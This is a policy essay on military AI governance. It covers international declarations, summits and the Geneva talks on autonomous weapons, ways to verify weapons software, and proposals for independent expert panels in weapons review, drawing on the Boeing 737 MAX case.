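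The first case may be more common, because unreliable weapons hurt their owners, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003. Armed forces therefore have a motive to test regardless of what their rivals do. But in a crisis, a short-lived advantage may be worth much more, and the same two states could move from the first case to the second.

Openness about rules can also cause alarm. In a counter-drone memo of September 2026, Hegseth told officials to treat delay as an operational risk. A foreign planner who read it would reasonably expect American tests to get shorter.

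### The 2023 declaration and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It calls on states to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life, and to check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features. States that endorse it also agree to release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

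The declaration is not binding, and no organization checks what its endorsers do. "Appropriate information" could mean a detailed test manual or a single press release. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its support, but it has since become less willing to sign texts of this kind.

That change was visible at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action, which included safeguards against malfunctions. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, according to Reuters. Neither the United States nor China signed. The principles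 included robust testing and, where security allowed, sharing information about national oversight.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, helped run five regional consultations between May and December 2025, before the Spanish summit. Afina (2026) reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that governments described progress since 2024 on national AI strategies, procurement and legal review. These are the governments' own accounts, so they are better evidence of their priorities than of results.

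The consultations revealed two obstacles to openness. Participants recognised that companies make many of the decisions about design, data and testing, so a government may not hold the information that another state wants. States also differ greatly in technical expertise, and a published test method gives little reassurance to a country with no engineers who can judge it. Participants wanted neutral, independent channels for dealing with other states and with industry, and many governments preferred to negotiate within the United Nations.

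Each consultation included a fictional scenario, which made the discussion more practical. Participants had to decide what assurances to demand when buying AI for electronic warfare, surveillance swarms and decision support, and how to respond to an incident. An exercise like this lets officials from different countries compare their test requirements without mentioning a real weapon.

### The Geneva talks

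Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, an expert group under the treaty agreed on a set of elements for a possible international instrument. The following week the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the elements included measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

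The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) was an earlier draft in the governments' negotiations. It said that states should test these weapons, including with realistic simulations, and should review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon selects or attacks targets. It also encouraged states to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records the complaint that testing and legal review appeared only as recommendations.

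The draft was firmer about investigations. Under it, states "must" have effective internal ways to investigate and report incidents that might violate the law of war. This requirement is narrower than the 2024 model practices, which would also cover accidents in exercises and leave open the possibility of an outside investigation.

Negotiators argued over the testing provisions. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia wanted "realistic" restored before "simulations" because realistic simulations give more confidence in a system. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. Austria's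 delegate also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

Predictability and reliability are among the main things tests of an autonomous weapon should measure. A state can measure them without an international text, but other states would then have more trouble asking for the evidence.

The September report also characterises a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. The chair recorded that a weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter, according to a United Nations transcript. Under the US directive, by contrast, intended use can exempt a weapon from senior review. The Altius drone, for example, could avoid senior US review and still fit the report's description if it is technically able to choose its own targets.

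The description covers any combination of weapons and other components "operating together". According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the combination in a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons may change from one attack to the next. A sensor that is not itself a weapon might then need a legal review because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. If so, a state might have trouble listing its own autonomous weapons, even if it wanted to be open about them.

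On 21 November 2026 the review conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states put off deciding whether the text would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. The decision creates no duty to test or disclose anything, so any such duty would have to come from the text the experts write.

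Accounts differ slightly on who blocked a stronger decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, while JURIST names Russia and the United States. Decisions under the treaty need consensus, so one opponent could have blocked it. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Russia told the September meeting that existing law was enough and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. Under that approach, Russia would not have to explain its tests to anyone.

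China's position is less clear. It welcomed the September report and said it supported developing rules for new technologies within the treaty, as long as states agreed on the next mandate by consensus. Chinese experts had also helped to write the model practices, which go further on testing and publication than anything China has signed at the summits. Their participation shows that such talks are possible, but the Chinese armed forces may not follow the practices.

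### Checking claims about software

The main objection to disclosure is that nobody can verify it. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but an autonomous mode may be a small part of a program that looks like any other update. Even an inspector who had examined a drone's software could not know what its owner installed afterwards.

Cryptography solves part of this problem. A state could publish a digital fingerprint of the software it tested, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The fingerprint would not reveal the design, and inspectors could later use it to check whether a drone carried the tested version. But they would need to read the drone's memory directly, and they could not check drones the state had hidden.

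Secrecy also has military value, as the Maven figures show. Supporters of openness usually reply that states can share their processes without sharing their designs. A state could publish how it chooses test conditions, what triggers a retest and who can stop a weapon, and still keep the weapon's error rates secret. Even Türkiye, which opposes a binding treaty, objected in September only to any requirement in the report that states share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A state can describe its test process without revealing any of these.

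This reply is convincing about accidents. If two navies know that a towed boat can accelerate unexpectedly, both can add a check at the pier without having to trust each other's motives. The reply is much weaker for promises of restraint, because a state can describe a careful approval process and still have a secret weapon outside it. Most states do not even publish the findings of their legal reviews.

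States could also compare how well their testers work. A neutral host could plant 20 faults in a dummy target recogniser that no army uses and give the same copy to each country's testers. The testers would report the faults they found, and the host would publish the scores. A country could score low on purpose to hide its skill, but it could not score high without methods that detect the faults. The scores would be evidence of the testers' competence, but not of whether a ministry under pressure gives them enough time. The model practices leave open whether the United Nations or another expert body should set standards for such work. A proposed international standards consortium could also act as host.

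## Outside experts on weapons-review committees

The idea of a standards consortium comes from a 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, four researchers at Harvard and one at the US Army War College. They argue that AI researchers should take part in every stage of regulating military AI. In weapons approval, this could mean that engineers and researchers from companies and universities sit on the review committees.

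Few outsiders now serve on weapons-review committees. In the United States, senior officials approve autonomous weapons with help from a working group open only to government employees and serving troops, and military lawyers carry out the legal reviews. Sweden's review body has members from outside the defence ministry, and the Dutch committee can call in outside experts, but there is little public evidence of what problems these outsiders have found.

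### Versions of the proposal

An earlier version came from the defence industry. Seraphin and Miles interviewed 12 specialists for *Toward a Balanced Approach*, a paper for a research institute of the National Defense Industrial Association, an American trade body. They report that military and policy voices often overwhelm technical ones in discussions of autonomous weapons. They want the Pentagon to set up teams drawn from operations, procurement, policy and technology development, and to use the teams' advice to keep revising its rules. They also recommend symposia and staff exchanges with companies and universities.

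One of their examples comes from biology. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which changes what a pathogen can do. The term was so broad that the pause also stopped work on seasonal flu vaccines. Scientists objected at two public symposia, and the government eventually limited special review to a small, high-risk group of experiments. Outsiders can therefore help make a rule narrower as well as stricter, which would be useful for distinguishing targeting software from weather-forecasting software. But Seraphin and Miles chose their examples because they were clear-cut, so the examples cannot show how often such consultation works.

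In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposed a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would give security clearances in advance to outside experts from several sectors and call on them in emergencies rather than for routine weapons reviews.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the most detailed case that regulators lack technical knowledge. They write that defence officials led the first efforts to regulate military AI with little scientific input, and that armed forces in several countries have since worried about their own lack of expertise. The paper relies on earlier publications for these claims and does not count the AI specialists on any review body. GAO's finding that the Pentagon's AI office had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts is more direct evidence. However, the Pentagon's test guidebooks explain the weaknesses of neural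 networks very well, so some people in the department clearly understand the subject, though there may be too few of them to examine every system.

The paper would give a military AI system extra oversight if it met two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, and the learning must bring risks such as misidentified targets or poor performance in unfamiliar places. Second, the AI must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it. Applied to systems from earlier sections, the criteria give these results:

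| System | Needs machine learning? | Contributes to decisions on lethal force? | Extra oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in 2003 | No | Yes | No |
| Loitering munition with a neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maven, when its AI proposes targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that sorts repair requests | Yes | No | No |

The criteria would cover Maven, which US weapons review can miss, but not Patriot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave conventional software such as Patriot's to older rules because they say it behaves more predictably, though that predictability did not help Patriot's crews in 2003.

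The proposed consortium would be a standing forum that states could join voluntarily. Members would write and revise standards for validating AI weapons, much as engineers revise internet protocols. The standards would include benchmarks, limits on how far performance may fall in new conditions, and records of failures that appear only after a weapon is fielded. They would give more weight to a model's performance than to whether anyone could explain its reasoning. AI researchers would help set thresholds and check claims.

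Governments would run the tests with their own staff to avoid revealing sensitive details. Yet the paper suggests that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, which would be difficult if only the government being audited saw the results. States that do the least testing would also have the least reason to join. A shared standard would still give legislators and journalists in member states specific requirements to ask their own ministries about.

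Giving outside experts a seat on the body that clears a particular weapon would go further than anything explicitly recommended in these texts. The nearest precedents are advisory bodies.

### Three advisory bodies

| | US Defense Innovation Board | British AI Ethics Advisory Panel | French defence ethics committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Technology executives, academics and others | Officials, academics, industry and civil society | 18 civilian and military members |
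| Access to secrets | Could hold classified sessions | Comments on policy, with no published role in weapons tests | Advises on general questions, with no published role in weapons tests |
| Power | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Published results | AI principles of 2019, among others | Minutes and membership lists | Opinions, including one on autonomy in lethal weapons in 2021 |
| Status | Merged into a new board in 2026 | Eleventh meeting in December 2025 | Set up in 2020 as a permanent body |

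The Defense Innovation Board had the clearest influence, though it had no formal power. In October 2019, after more than a year of consultation that included public meetings, it voted for five principles: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon adopted them in 2020, and since 2023 Directive 3000.09 has required autonomous weapons to follow them as a condition of approval.

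The board could not make later leaders care about the principles. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The board also had an obvious conflict-of-interest problem. Its chair in 2019 was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who still owned a large stake in its parent company. General principles do little to favour one supplier over another, but that stake would disqualify him from reviewing a Google product.

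Hegseth ordered the board's merger with the Defense Science Board on 29 January 2026, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). Air University's *This Week in DOW* describes the new board as a group of scientists and private-sector experts. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced a closed three-day session in May. The members were to study classified material and vote on whether the Pentagon should add test facilities on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, to its list of major test ranges.

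The meeting shows that outsiders can work with classified information and vote on advice about testing. The older Defense Science Board came closer to a safety review in 2005, when it criticised the failure to fix Patriot's identification system, but this was after three airmen had died. The new board would also be an awkward choice for reviewing weapons, because it is part of Emil Michael's research office and he votes in the first senior review.

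Britain's panel has a broader membership. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) list an engineer from the arms maker BAE Systems, academics from Oxford and Portsmouth, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, who campaigns for new rules on autonomous weapons. Members with such different views are less likely to all overlook the same problem. But the ministry's own chief scientific adviser chaired the meeting, and the ministry states on its website that the panel has no authority to make decisions.

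The panel has also had little time. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) set out a plan for frequent meetings at first and then quarterly ones, which would have meant about 20 by the end of 2025, but the panel had held 11. The December 2025 meeting was scheduled for 90 minutes, and if all 11 were that long, the panel has met for less than 17 hours in five years. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) reports that one member told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that the panel had so far only commented on drafts. She said that an hour and a half of discussion "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues.

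The panel has become more open, probably partly because of pressure from members and campaigners. At first the ministry had not decided when to reveal that the panel existed. In 2023 the independent members were pressing for transparency while the ministry refused to publish minutes, according to *Military AI* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, which obtained papers through a freedom-of-information request. In February 2025 the ministry's second-highest official told members that publication was routine, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025).

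France's committee answers broader ethical questions. In its 2021 opinion, it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions that keep commanders in control. The French government had already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, so it is hard to tell how much difference the opinion made.

None of the three bodies is known to have examined a weapon's test data before the weapon was approved. They are good evidence that a ministry can take advice from outsiders, but very weak evidence that outsiders would find a fault in a neural network.

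### Executives in uniform and the expert reserve

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted part-time advice on technology projects and recruitment. It said the four would not work on projects from which they or their employers could profit. It announced no role for them in weapons review.

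In June 2026, the White House used section 5(b) of NSPM-11 to give the head of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 120 days to start creating an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. They would help with AI problems in national security "as needed". The section does not mention weapons review.

The 120 days ended on 3 October. On 1 December the agency briefly put a draft recruitment page online by mistake, as Wolfram reported in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026). According to the draft, volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, partly by explaining where advanced models fail. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances and could not advise on matters involving their own employers. The agency was still working out detailed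 conflict-of-interest rules with ethics officials.

Weapons reviewers need experts who can explain where models fail. But when an expert arrives in an emergency, the system is usually already in use, which is when its faults are most expensive to correct.

Both routes also give outsiders the formal status of insiders. A Palantir executive cannot join the directive's working group as a civilian but might qualify while on duty as a reserve officer. Any such appointment should depend on the person's financial interests, which remain the same during reserve duty.

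### What outsiders could add

An engineer who has spent years training image-recognition models has seen many of them fail. The engineer might immediately ask whether the test plan for the hypothetical loitering munition used frames from the same video in both the training and the test images. If the engineer raised this before the first senior review, the maker could collect new images cheaply, but a year later it might have to repeat the tests.

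The size of the benefit depends on whether outsiders notice different faults from those that officials notice. Suppose that government reviewers catch 70% of serious faults, and that outsiders would catch half of them on their own. If the two groups' misses are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The outsiders would then halve the number of missed faults. But if both groups read the same summary from the programme office, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the benefit could be close to zero.

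Outside experts would only help estimate the error rate. As in the Anthropic dispute, officials who answer to the public should decide whether that rate is acceptable.

### The warning from the 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies too heavily on a company's experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees check designs on its behalf, because the makers have more engineers and know their own aircraft best. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, whose new software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

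A House of Representatives committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and reported in 2020. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Safety assessments usually assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees in such roles said they had felt undue pressure.

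Even after the crashes, a committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective. The FAA could not easily have hired enough engineers to do the work itself. That December, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who could act for it and forbade companies to interfere with those people's work.

A university researcher on a weapons panel would be in a much better position than those employees, who were paid by the company they were checking, but subtler conflicts would remain. The researcher might hope for a grant or a job from the weapon's maker. An engineer from a rival company might exaggerate a fault or learn a trade secret. Members who want reappointment may also go easy on the ministry that chooses them. This is a form of capture, the gradual tendency of overseers to side with those they oversee.

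The FAA's dependence on Boeing's knowledge is the closer parallel. Since the 2025 cuts, the Pentagon's independent testing office has had fewer people to question a maker's claims, and a panel of volunteers could become an excuse not to replace the staff it lost. Part-time experts can check the work of permanent staff but cannot do all of it. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a "band aid" when discussing the new reserve, according to *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*.

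Secrecy also makes it harder to appoint outside experts. Clearances at the Secret level typically take several months, and many require US citizenship, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts in America, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. Every extra person who knows a weapon's weaknesses is also another target for foreign spies. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that classified work can restrict what academics publish and with whom they collaborate. They want universities to protect academics from being drawn into such work without a clear choice. This concern conflicts somewhat with their call for more researchers in military oversight, so committee membership would have to be voluntary and limited in time.

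### A workable panel

The Pentagon could avoid many of these problems with a separate panel that advises the senior officials who approve weapons. Five reviewers, drawn from a larger pool, would examine each system. They would meet before the officials approve development and again after operational testing.

The pool of eligible outside experts would be small. Suppose 1,000 people in the country know enough about image recognition. If 400 are not citizens, half of the rest have a stake in a likely supplier, and one in five of those left is willing to go through clearance, 60 remain. With so few people, the panel could not examine every software update. The two criteria from the 2025 paper would be a sensible first filter for deciding what the panel reviews, though officials should also be able to refer a system like Patriot to it.

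Experts who lack clearances could still help design tests without seeing the weapon or its test results. For example, a foreign researcher at an American university could develop tests on an unclassified dummy recogniser, and cleared staff could then run the same tests on the real one.

For the loitering munition, each reviewer would declare employers, shares, grants and consulting work from the past three years. An ethics official outside the programme would remove anyone with a stake in the maker, a subcontractor or a losing bidder. The remaining reviewers would agree not to work for any of those companies for two years afterwards. The panel should question the maker's engineers as witnesses, because they know the network best. The engineers would leave before the panel discussed its findings.

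The reviewers would need the record of every test dive, including aborted ones, along with the images and the software version used. In the earlier retraining example, a summary would have shown the better average but not the extra errors with tractors. Reviewers should also be able to ask government testers for more trials, because the maker may never have photographed a tractor under a tarpaulin.

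Each reviewer would sign the findings or write a dissent. The approving officials would receive every dissent unedited and have to answer it in writing before fielding the munition. If they went ahead over an objection, the congressional defence committees would receive the dissent and the answer, in classified form if necessary. This would have made it harder for a result like Boeing's ten-second test to stay inside the company, provided the panel had a right to all the test data.

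Giving the panel a veto would be a mistake, since five unelected specialists would then decide what the armed forces may use. A deadline would address concerns about delay. If the panel had 30 days and did not finish, the officials could proceed, but the review would be recorded as incomplete. In an emergency, they could field the weapon first and have the panel examine it within, say, 60 days.

The director of operational testing would be a better host for the panel than the research office, because the director already answers to Congress and has no vote in the senior review. The director's office would need extra staff for the work. US law on advisory committees would probably apply to a panel with outside members, but the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's closed meeting shows that the law allows classified discussion.

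Before creating such a panel, the Pentagon could test whether it would be worthwhile. Officials could take the file of an old system whose faults are now known, remove any mention of them, and give it separately to government reviewers and to cleared outsiders. If the outsiders found nothing that the government reviewers had missed, the money would be better spent on permanent testers.
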